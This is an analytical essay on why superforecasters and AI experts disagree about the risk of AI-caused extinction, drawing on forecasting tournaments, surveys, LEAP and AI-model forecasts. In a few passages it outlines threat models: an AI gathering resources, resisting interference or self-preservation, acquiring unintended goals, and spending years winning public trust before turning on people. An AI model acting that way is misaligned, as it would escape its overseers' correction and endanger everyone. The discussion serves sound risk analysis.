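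The two sides also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals. Skeptics argued that an AI could want any number of things, few of which would require killing everyone, and that deception and violence would have drawbacks for it. Gus, a skeptic, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, but his overall estimate of the risk was only 0.5%, so most of his optimism must come from other steps in the argument. Stella argued that even a limited goal can give an AI reason to gather resources and resist interference, and that someone will eventually build a capable system with an unlimited goal. Training can also fail unnoticed if an AI learns a goal that looks right in training but leads to different behaviour in new situations.

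The groups also disagreed about how hard it is to kill everyone. Skeptics pointed to places such as Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 people in northern Canada reachable only by air or sea. Pascal, a concerned participant, answered that an AI might first spend years winning public support and reshaping the world until few people lived anywhere so remote. On this view, isolation protects people only if the AI has to act quickly.

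The last disagreement is about how well society would respond. James compared humanity to an immune system that reacts to each harm. He said his forecast was low partly because AI safety researchers' forecasts were high, since worried people take precautions. Riley, a concerned participant, pointed to close calls with nuclear weapons and the weak response to climate change, and said regulation usually comes years after the first problems.

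Only the first of these is mainly about timing, but it affects the others. Slower progress gives governments more time to respond and researchers more time to learn what goals AI systems acquire. The study doesn't show which disagreement matters most, because Rosenberg and colleagues didn't collect each group's probabilities for the four steps.

Modest differences at each step would produce the whole gap. Suppose a catastrophe requires dangerous AI by 2100, dangerous goals, the means to kill everyone and an inadequate response. Someone who gives each step a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 20%. Someone who gives each step 18.6% arrives at 0.12%. Their estimates differ by a factor of less than four at each step but by a factor of 167 overall.

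### Where each side starts

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to disaster is closer to the skeptics' way of thinking. Teshi, a concerned participant, called this approach "default-success" and preferred "default-failure", the concerned group's argument that survival requires many things to go right. Four probabilities of 67% multiply to about 20%, so the chance of disaster is about 20% if disaster requires all four conditions and about 80% if survival does.

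Rosenberg and colleagues traced this choice to differences in worldview, though they describe their evidence as observations rather than a detailed analysis. The skeptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes and humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group tended to start from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter.

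Neither comparison fits well. Humanity's long survival is weak evidence about a danger that didn't exist before. Humans and the species they displaced didn't design or train each other, and many less intelligent animals survive. Blake, a skeptic, pointed out that nobody has tried to hunt down every last cockroach. A concerned participant could answer that the large mammals died out without anyone intending it.

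On the call where they discussed AI safeguards, Wesley also asked Blake to imagine aliens far more intelligent than humans who needed a different atmosphere. Wesley asked whether Blake thought humanity would survive that, or only doubted that anything like it would happen this century. Blake didn't rule out either possibility. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for a million developments nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why nearly all of those should turn out well for humans, since most random arrangements of the world's atoms contain no people. That is a fair challenge to the idea that complexity protects humans, but the future won't be a random arrangement, because billions of people will be trying to stay alive.

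The groups also differed in how much they trusted multi-step theoretical arguments. Skeptics wanted real examples of dangerous behaviour, and Blake noted that nobody could check the theory of AI risk by experiment or an agreed mathematical model. Stella granted that long arguments built on vague concepts are often wrong, but Wesley denied that this one was long. In Wesley's version, people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. The two sides disagreed about how many steps the argument has, which matters a great deal if each step lowers the probability.

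### Two studies of other people

The 22 participants may be unusual, so it helps to see whether similar divisions appear elsewhere. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, about nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Average agreement with some of the statements, on a scale from 1 to 5, was:

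| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-surpassing AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups disagreed about timing and somewhat more about control. They nearly agreed that AI will try to preserve itself. But about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and the published percentages imply that only seven or eight respondents were safety researchers. The statements are also loosely worded. Since 42% agreed that such AI is too far away to worry about and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, some respondents presumably agreed with both.

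Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting it. About 63% of the experts either hadn't heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Asking experts to read a short passage on AI risk had no clear effect. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence that unfamiliarity isn't the main explanation, because its skeptics were well-read.

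In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and used the models to identify the "root" disagreements in each pair, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled the others. About 40% of the root disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values.

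Their comparison of two guests, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, shows how disagreements about timing and outcome can be mixed together. One root disagreement was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other disagreements depended on it. Another was whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a disaster caused by a bad one. Slower progress would give safety measures more time to keep up, but it wouldn't settle whether the world could recover.

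Koçak and colleagues summarise the whole debate as a dispute over whether AI is a designed object that its makers can control or a process whose abilities and failures they cannot fully foresee. This is close to Field's split between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent, and to the disagreement about goals in the adversarial collaboration. Three studies with different participants and methods therefore found disagreement about what kind of thing AI is, as well as about when it will arrive.

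The percentages from the podcast need more caution. Two reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they checked only the extraction, not how the models classified disagreements. The classification also has no category for disagreement about what counts as good evidence, so it could easily miss the dispute over theoretical arguments. Koçak and colleagues write that the adversarial collaboration also traced the dispute to causal models and forecasts rather than morals, but this leaves out the differences in worldview that Rosenberg and colleagues considered fundamental.

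### One outcome, one date

A range of probabilities means little without a specified outcome and deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of "doom" from 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Yampolskiy. It warns that many of these estimates have no timeframe and that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or a permanent loss of human control.

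Readers can also confuse different questions within the adversarial collaboration. The 30% to 40% range can't be used to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction this century, because it includes outcomes in which humanity survives but is miserable, as well as disasters eight centuries away. It would be equally wrong to use the 0.12% to 20% range to plan for AI-enabled dictatorship, since that range doesn't include dictatorship.

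A person can hold several ranges at once, as long as they are consistent. Three of the six bad outcomes are kinds of extinction, so both ends of the range for at least one of the six happening by 2100 must be at least as high as those for extinction by 2100. Extending the deadline can't lower either end. But the range can still widen or narrow. Here it widened from 20 to 27 percentage points when the list of outcomes became longer, and narrowed to 10 when the deadline moved to 3023.

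## Checking whether accuracy records favour one group

If one group were known to forecast better, an outsider could lean toward its end of the range for any outcome and deadline. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, so the comparison has to use questions that have already resolved. The largest set of these comes from the 2022 tournament.

### The first 38 answers

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute counts 172 questions in the tournament instead of 59, presumably because it treats each deadline as a separate question.

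Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile. Since scores on these questions did differ between good and poor forecasters, a large difference in skill between superforecasters and experts would probably have shown up.

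Individual forecasters, however, failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. People who expect the world to go on much as before do well on these questions, and many of the skeptics in the 2023 study approached AI that way. Such questions provide little evidence of how well that approach works when something changes quickly.

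The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, an improvement more than five times the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. The median was still no more accurate than the algorithm that extended the trend.

### The experts' lead on AI

On AI, the two groups' records differ more. Four of the resolved questions concerned AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. These are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened:

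| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

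Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were less wrong. On the Olympiad question, for example, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a squared error of 0.84 and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a squared error of 0.95, both of which are poor scores.

We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much the experts' lead should count. If the four outcomes were independent tests, the ratios would multiply to 65, and an onlooker who began with even odds on which group better understood AI progress would end up 98% confident in the experts. But the tests aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If we count them as a single test with a typical ratio of 2.8, the onlooker ends up at 74%, and the right answer lies somewhere between 74% and 98%.

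Later forecasts show the same ordering. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

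Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He mostly compared central forecasts with outcomes instead of applying a scoring rule. But his own forecasts were often too low as well. He expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already solved 94% by September 2026. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now.

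Experts outside the tournament have made some large errors too. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Superforecasters were also surprised. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of such a solution that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, though, the skeptics, who were mostly superforecasters, had given AI a 20% chance of solving a famous problem by 2030, while the concerned participants had given it only 10%, so the skeptics did better on that question.

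People who worry about AI can forecast it well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the forecasts of 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the score on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were close on most of the other benchmarks, but expected AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

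Epoch AI also compared forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group forecast the next year's benchmark results slightly better, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about two times in five.

### From faster progress to greater danger

The experts have understood AI progress better than the superforecasters. If they gave higher risk estimates mainly because they expected faster progress, it would follow that they are also closer to the truth about AI's dangers. We can use a 2026 survey to estimate how much of the gap these expectations could explain.

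The survey is part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to question AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

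| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The same experts therefore consider a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, which was 5.6 times the superforecasters' median of 2.13%. Different expectations about speed could explain nearly all of that gap only if the superforecasters had been certain of slow progress and the experts certain of rapid progress.

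The experts were far from certain about the four AI outcomes, giving them an average probability of roughly 25%, compared with roughly 10% from the superforecasters. As an illustration, if those were the groups' probabilities of rapid progress, and slow progress were the only alternative, the LEAP experts' conditional estimates would put the risk by 2100 at 2.8% for the superforecasters and 4% for the experts, only 1.4 times as high. The rest of the gap would have to come from what each group expects AI to do once it exists, which benchmark scores don't test.

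(I've assumed the chances of rapid progress because LEAP's early figures for its scenarios are hard to interpret. After readers objected to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its description of a question that had asked panellists to predict other people's judgements.)

The experts' lead on AI may also owe something to a general optimism about technology that happened to suit the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts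 expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

The AI results still give superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates. Someone who in 2022 thought rapid progress was unlikely, but agrees that it would be dangerous, should now see more risk, even if they don't accept the experts' view of how AI systems will behave. In the illustration above, moving from a 10% to a 25% chance of rapid progress raises their estimate of the risk from 2.8% to 4%, well below the tournament experts' 12%.

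### What a tie is worth

Whether the overall tie is a reason to favour neither group depends on what a reader believed beforehand. A reader who discounted the experts because they lacked a forecasting record should now discount them less, since they matched people who have one. Anyone who assumed that specialists must beat generalists in their own field should now be less confident of that. Only readers who already trusted the two groups equally have little reason to change their view.

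The overall score also averages across subjects, so the four AI questions, though few, are better evidence about how fast AI will improve.

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether accurate forecasters hold particular views about the distant future. It divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So readers can't defend a low or high estimate of AI risk by saying that the best forecasters in the tournament held it.

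A correlation near zero doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and because luck is unrelated to beliefs about 2100, it makes any real relationship between skill and those beliefs look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that can be distinguished from zero with 169 people. The institute describes the evidence as limited.

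We also don't know whether skill at forecasting three years ahead carries over to forecasting most of a century ahead. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, when the institute plans to compare short-run accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the experts' probability (99% against 91%), which would hardly count against the experts.

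The same arithmetic is even less helpful for catastrophe. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and the experts put it at 0.35%. If the world reaches 2031 without one, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability 1.003 times as high as the experts did. Someone who began by thinking each group equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters a 50.1% chance. Both groups expect several years without a catastrophe, so those years can't show which group is right about the rest of the century.

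### Whether the gap persists in 2026

LEAP polls superforecasters separately from experts, so its results should show whether the two groups still disagree. They mostly agree on the questions for which the Forecasting Research Institute has published both medians in its summary of the ninth wave. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Both superforecasters and experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

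The superforecasters were therefore slightly more worried than the experts about a serious accident or attack, but this is compatible with a large gap on catastrophe. In the 2023 study, the two sides' medians differed by a factor of less than five for a broad set of bad outcomes by 2100, and by a factor of 167 for existential catastrophe. An event that kills 50 people is far milder than an existential catastrophe, so one would expect the two sides to agree about it even if their views had not changed.

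The summary gives the experts' median probabilities for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity but not the superforecasters', so whether the old gap persists is still an open question. LEAP's experts give 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, lower than the 5% and 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave. In log odds, LEAP's experts are about halfway between the tournament's experts and superforecasters for both dates.

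The experts in the later study were probably less worried because the two studies recruited different people. It would be surprising if AI experts had become less worried during four years in which AI advanced faster than most forecasts. The tournament had few AI experts, and effective altruists, who tend to worry about AI, were common among its experts overall. If so, part of the gap in 2022 came from who took part, and a wider panel of experts would have been closer to the superforecasters.

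The superforecasters may also have changed their views since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, both groups expected AI to have a greater impact on society than they had about nine months earlier. Comparing LEAP's experts with the superforecasters of 2022 could therefore confuse a change over time with a difference between the groups.

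### Forecasts by AI models

AI models are a third kind of forecaster, and they now have a short-run record to compare. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which collects forecasts from four leading AI models. According to AIRO, the models run every week, and each one searches the web and reads sources before giving its probabilities. The dashboard reports the median of the four.

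AIRO counts a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the global population, with AI as the proximate cause. That is close enough to the earlier definitions for a rough comparison. The AIRO figures here are those for the launch, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

| Forecasters | Deaths that count as a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
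|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | More than 10% within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | More than 10% within five years | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, LEAP 2026 | More than 10% within five years | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, AIRO 2026 | At least 10% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' estimates are close to those of the tournament's experts and more than double those of LEAP's experts for 2050 and 2100. If skill on short-run questions led forecasters to low estimates of AI risk, we would expect the models' estimates to be close to the superforecasters', because the models now forecast about as well on such questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance.

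Some of the evidence for the models' skill is weaker than it looks. The institute reported in July 2026 that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test. Part of that test uses questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price. In August, Dominus (2026) examined the results in *The copier line* and found that, after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested, no forecaster, human or AI, had beaten that price. A model can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the market price, but that doesn't help it forecast a catastrophe in 2100.

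The models' forecasts are also weak evidence about which group is right, because they aren't independent of the groups' views. A model that searches the web can find the tournament's medians and the arguments on both sides, and its estimate may largely repeat them. All four models do well on short-run questions, but they disagree about the probability of catastrophe by 2050, with forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

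Their median is not very stable either. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%, down from 6% at the launch. A change of that size within weeks, for an event up to 24 years away, may reflect how the models answer more than any news about the risk.

Harford sees more promise in AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can observe whether those disasters happen, and the results may provide evidence about larger ones. The forecasts cover several levels of harm, such as incidents that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, with deadlines starting at six months. These forecasts could give the models a track record on harm from AI, which is closer to the disputed question than scores on a mathematics test.

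## Deciding what the failure to agree is evidence of

The accuracy records give an onlooker little reason to side with either group, but the disagreement itself may be informative. If reasonable people who share what they know should end up with the same probability, then some participants in these studies were unreasonable, withheld something or didn't listen. An onlooker who knew which ones could give their forecasts less weight.

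### Theorems that predict agreement

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who meet certain conditions must have identical probability estimates, even if they have seen different evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the conditions. Everyone must follow Bayes' rule and start from the same prior, which is the probability a person gives before seeing any evidence. Their current estimates and their rationality must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end.

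The theorem works because another person's estimate is evidence. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two such people can reach agreement just by taking turns announcing their estimates and revising them each time. If there are finitely many things either could have learned, they will agree after a finite number of turns.

Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Ann sees evidence that is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, which takes her to 17%. Ben sees separate evidence that is equally strong in the other direction, which takes him to 0.2%. When Ann announces 17%, Ben knows where she started, so he can tell that her evidence multiplied her odds by ten. He multiplies his own odds by ten and returns to 2%. When he announces this, Ann can tell that his evidence cancels hers, so she also returns to 2%,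 and they agree without having described their evidence to each other.

Ann and Ben each change their odds tenfold in a single exchange. In the 22-person adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median odds fell by only a quarter over eight weeks, and the skeptics' rose by only a fifth.

The participants in the two studies violated all of Aumann's conditions to some degree. Bostrom and colleagues consider identical priors an especially doubtful assumption, and they point out that it is hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' forecasts, so they didn't know what the others believed. A few forecasts in the adversarial collaboration were incoherent, which violates Bayes' rule. The two groups also doubted each other's reasoning, so a skeptic who heard "20%" didn't infer, as Ben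 would, that the speaker had seen something important.

Small departures from a common prior can't explain a gap of 20 percentage points, though. In 2013, the game theorist Ziv Hellman showed that if Aumann's other conditions hold, people with nearly common priors can have only small disagreements, measured by the bets they would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and that the winner could collect. At a price of $10, someone at 20% expects to gain $10 by buying it, and someone at 0.12% expects to gain $9.88 by selling it. Each expected gain is about a ninth of the $90 the seller could lose. Under Hellman's theorem, both can expect that much while knowing the other does too only if their priors are far apart. For the 2022 tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3%, each side's expected gain is only about $1.30, so nearly common priors could account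 for that disagreement.

### How shared evidence can widen the gap

Even perfect agreement about new evidence need not bring people together. Suppose a skeptic at 0.12% and a concerned participant at 20% see the same evidence and agree exactly on how much likelier it is if catastrophe is coming:

| How many times likelier the evidence is if catastrophe is coming | Skeptic | Concerned | Gap (points) | Gap (log odds) |
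|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 | 5.34 |
| Equally likely | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 5.34 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 | 5.34 |
| 100 | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85 | 5.34 |
| 1,000 | 54.6% | 99.6% | 45 | 5.34 |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 99.96% | 7.6 | 5.34 |

When two people both update exactly as Bayes' rule requires, evidence that is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming more than triples the gap between them in percentage points, though the gap in log odds stays the same. Alarming evidence would have to be thousands of times more likely if catastrophe is coming to bring them within ten points of each other, while a single piece of reassuring evidence of moderate strength would bring them within three. So if the groups move further apart after an alarming event, that doesn't show that either side ignored it.

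### Different priors

Rosenberg and colleagues cite priors when they discuss why neither group gave much weight to the other's opinions. They point out that the participants started with different beliefs, and that comments and calls gave them little new evidence about what AI will do.

Forecasters can easily derive very different priors from the same facts. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, apply Laplace's rule of succession to the chance that natural causes wipe out humanity in the next century. By this rule, if something has not happened in n periods, its probability in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Humanity has survived the last 100 centuries, which gives 1/102, or about 1%, and they treat this as an upper limit. Someone who counts the roughly 3,000 centuries since *Homo sapiens* appeared gets about 0.03%. Critch and Krueger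 think that people could cause their own extinction this century in ways the natural record doesn't cover, so they would not accept either number for AI. Forecasters can't settle how many centuries to count, or whether to count them at all, by learning more about AI systems.

If priors were the only difference, a shared argument would move both groups in the same direction and by the same distance in log odds. The medians don't fit this well. In the tournament, both groups became less worried. The evidence that took the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38% should have taken the AI experts from 6% to 4.6%, but they ended at 3%. In the adversarial collaboration, the medians moved in opposite directions. This is weak evidence that the groups differ in more than their priors, because the changes were small, many of the tournament's experts dropped out, and news may have affected the groups differently.

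An onlooker who accepts this explanation needs a prior of their own, because judging who argued better won't settle the matter. They should ask which comparison they would have chosen before they knew what answer it gave. They can also ask where the participants' priors came from. A researcher with a prior of 20% has some reason to doubt it if they would have started at 0.1% in a different profession. The same applies to a superforecaster with a prior of 0.1% who would have started at 20% after working in AI safety.

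### Different readings of the same evidence

Two people with the same prior will also drift apart if they disagree about what the evidence means. The conditional forecasts make this measurable, because dividing a person's odds after an event by their odds before it gives the likelihood ratio they assign to it. For the question about whether evaluators will find three dangerous abilities in AI models, some of the ratios were:

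| Participant | Risk now | Risk if evaluators find the abilities | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint (skeptic) | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.2 |
| Riley (concerned) | 30% | 35% | 1.3 |
| Blake (skeptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 1.1 |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 1.5 |

Flint gave the finding a 1% chance and Riley gave it 55%, but they would interpret it in almost the same way. Because they differ on how likely it is and mostly agree on what it would mean, learning the answer would remove 23% of their disagreement, as measured by the value of discrimination. That is more than four times as much as for the median pair.

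Other participants disagreed even about whether the finding would make them more or less worried. Xander and Zoe were both in the concerned group, but Xander would add ten points to his estimate because the finding would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner, while Zoe would be slightly less worried because it would mean evaluators were doing their job. James, a skeptic, expected such a finding to make people work harder on safeguards. These differences don't match the division between the two groups, so they can't by themselves explain why one group is near 0.1% and the other near 20%.

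The groups did differ systematically in how they read theoretical arguments. This difference alone would produce the whole gap if everyone began at 0.12%, the concerned group took the theoretical case for AI risk as evidence 208 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, and the skeptics took it as no evidence. The actual difference was less extreme, since both groups admitted that their preferred way of reasoning can fail. The concerned group knew that people had often predicted upheaval from technologies that turned out to matter little. The skeptics knew that no past case is a perfect guide to an unusual event and that big changes sometimes come quickly.

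This is the most hopeful explanation for an onlooker, who can check each interpretation of the evidence separately. Each side can state its likelihood ratios before an event, as these participants did, and the onlooker can see which side forecasts more accurately on questions that resolve. Rosenberg and colleagues also propose testing whether people who trust multi-step theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than people who don't.

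### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Experienced people often know more than they can explain. A mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. If AI researchers have this kind of knowledge about AI, we should expect them to agree among themselves, fail to convince outsiders in a written debate, and have more success passing the knowledge on to people who work beside them.

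Some participants on both sides of the adversarial collaboration made remarks that point this way. Ash, a skeptic, doubted catastrophes that don't depend on great advances in robotics, and wondered whether this came from being "too aware of the foibles of machines". Ume, a concerned participant, thought that clever combinations of existing methods could produce superintelligence, but was uncomfortable giving more detail in a fairly public setting. Ume could presumably have explained further, but an opponent can't use withheld knowledge any more than knowledge that nobody can express. Bostrom and colleagues list such withholding among the obstacles to agreement, since sharing information can be dangerous.

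The concerned group's final forecasts ranged widely, from 2.4% to 55%, which is evidence against the idea that its members share an insight. AI experts did give higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI advances that occurred, as one would expect if people learn about AI's progress by working with it. But nobody has worked with an AI that tried to kill everyone, so it is less clear where an instinct about catastrophe would come from. Superforecasters may also have an instinct, which they can't fully explain, for how often alarming stories come true.

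If this kind of knowledge is behind the disagreement, an onlooker should judge people by their results on the most similar questions available, and should not hold a lost argument against them. The onlooker should also expect more from a different kind of study, such as those Rosenberg and colleagues suggest, with a smaller group of people who work especially well together or with participants who spend time together in person over a longer period.

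### Motivated reasoning and loyalty to a group

People in both groups had reasons to prefer their own conclusion. A safety researcher's career makes more sense if AI is dangerous, and a superforecaster's reputation depends on not being taken in by dramatic stories. If such motives matter, we should expect people to judge evidence by the conclusion it supports and to follow their own group more readily than the facts.

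The failure to agree may partly reflect confirmation bias and group loyalty. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for confirming evidence, and some remarks in the adversarial collaboration were less than friendly. Blake wrote that the concerned group spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". When asked to state that group's best arguments, Blake wrote one in its voice that opened with a complaint about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". Group loyalty may also help explain why participants gave weight to changes of mind on their own side.

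The concerned group's changes are harder to explain as motivated reasoning. All six concerned participants who changed their forecasts lowered them, which made their own field look slightly less urgent. Early reviewers of the study suggested that personality might matter and that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences, but the organisers didn't test this.

Failing to persuade someone is poor evidence of their motives. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) describes earlier work in which an AI substantially and durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by offering evidence against their particular claims. Many people had assumed that evidence couldn't persuade these believers because they wanted to believe, but the beliefs had seemed immovable partly because few believers had ever met a detailed answer to their own reasons.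 Unlike an AI arguing about a past event, the 22 participants had no established facts about the year 2100 to draw on.

If people on both sides have motives to keep their views, their stubbornness is less informative, but those motives don't show who is wrong. An onlooker could give extra weight to people who moved against their apparent interest, but the clearest cases in the adversarial collaboration moved in opposite directions. One concerned participant went from 60% to 30%, and one skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1%.

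### Doubts about the other side's reliability

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed and equally likely to judge a question correctly. Many philosophers think that peers who find they disagree should each move their opinion toward the other's, while others think that a person who reasoned well may keep their original opinion. Neither position requires anyone to move toward the opinion of a person they consider less reliable.

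Participants made such judgements openly, most clearly when skeptics said they would ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that someone who thinks the other side reasons badly today can easily imagine the same people changing their minds in 2030 for equally bad reasons.

A low forecast requires much more distrust of the other side than a high one. Suppose a skeptic allows some chance that the concerned group's 20% is right, and thinks there is no risk if it is wrong. To end up at 0.12%, the skeptic can give the concerned group at most a 0.6% chance of being right. A concerned participant who would otherwise put the risk at about 40% could give the skeptics an even chance of being right and still end up at 20%.

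A skeptic could object that people have predicted many disasters, and that giving each prediction a 1% chance would soon add up to near-certain doom. Blake cited the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. This is a good argument against deferring to every alarm, but it is weaker here because few of those alarms came from specialists who expected human extinction and were willing to defend the case for eight weeks.

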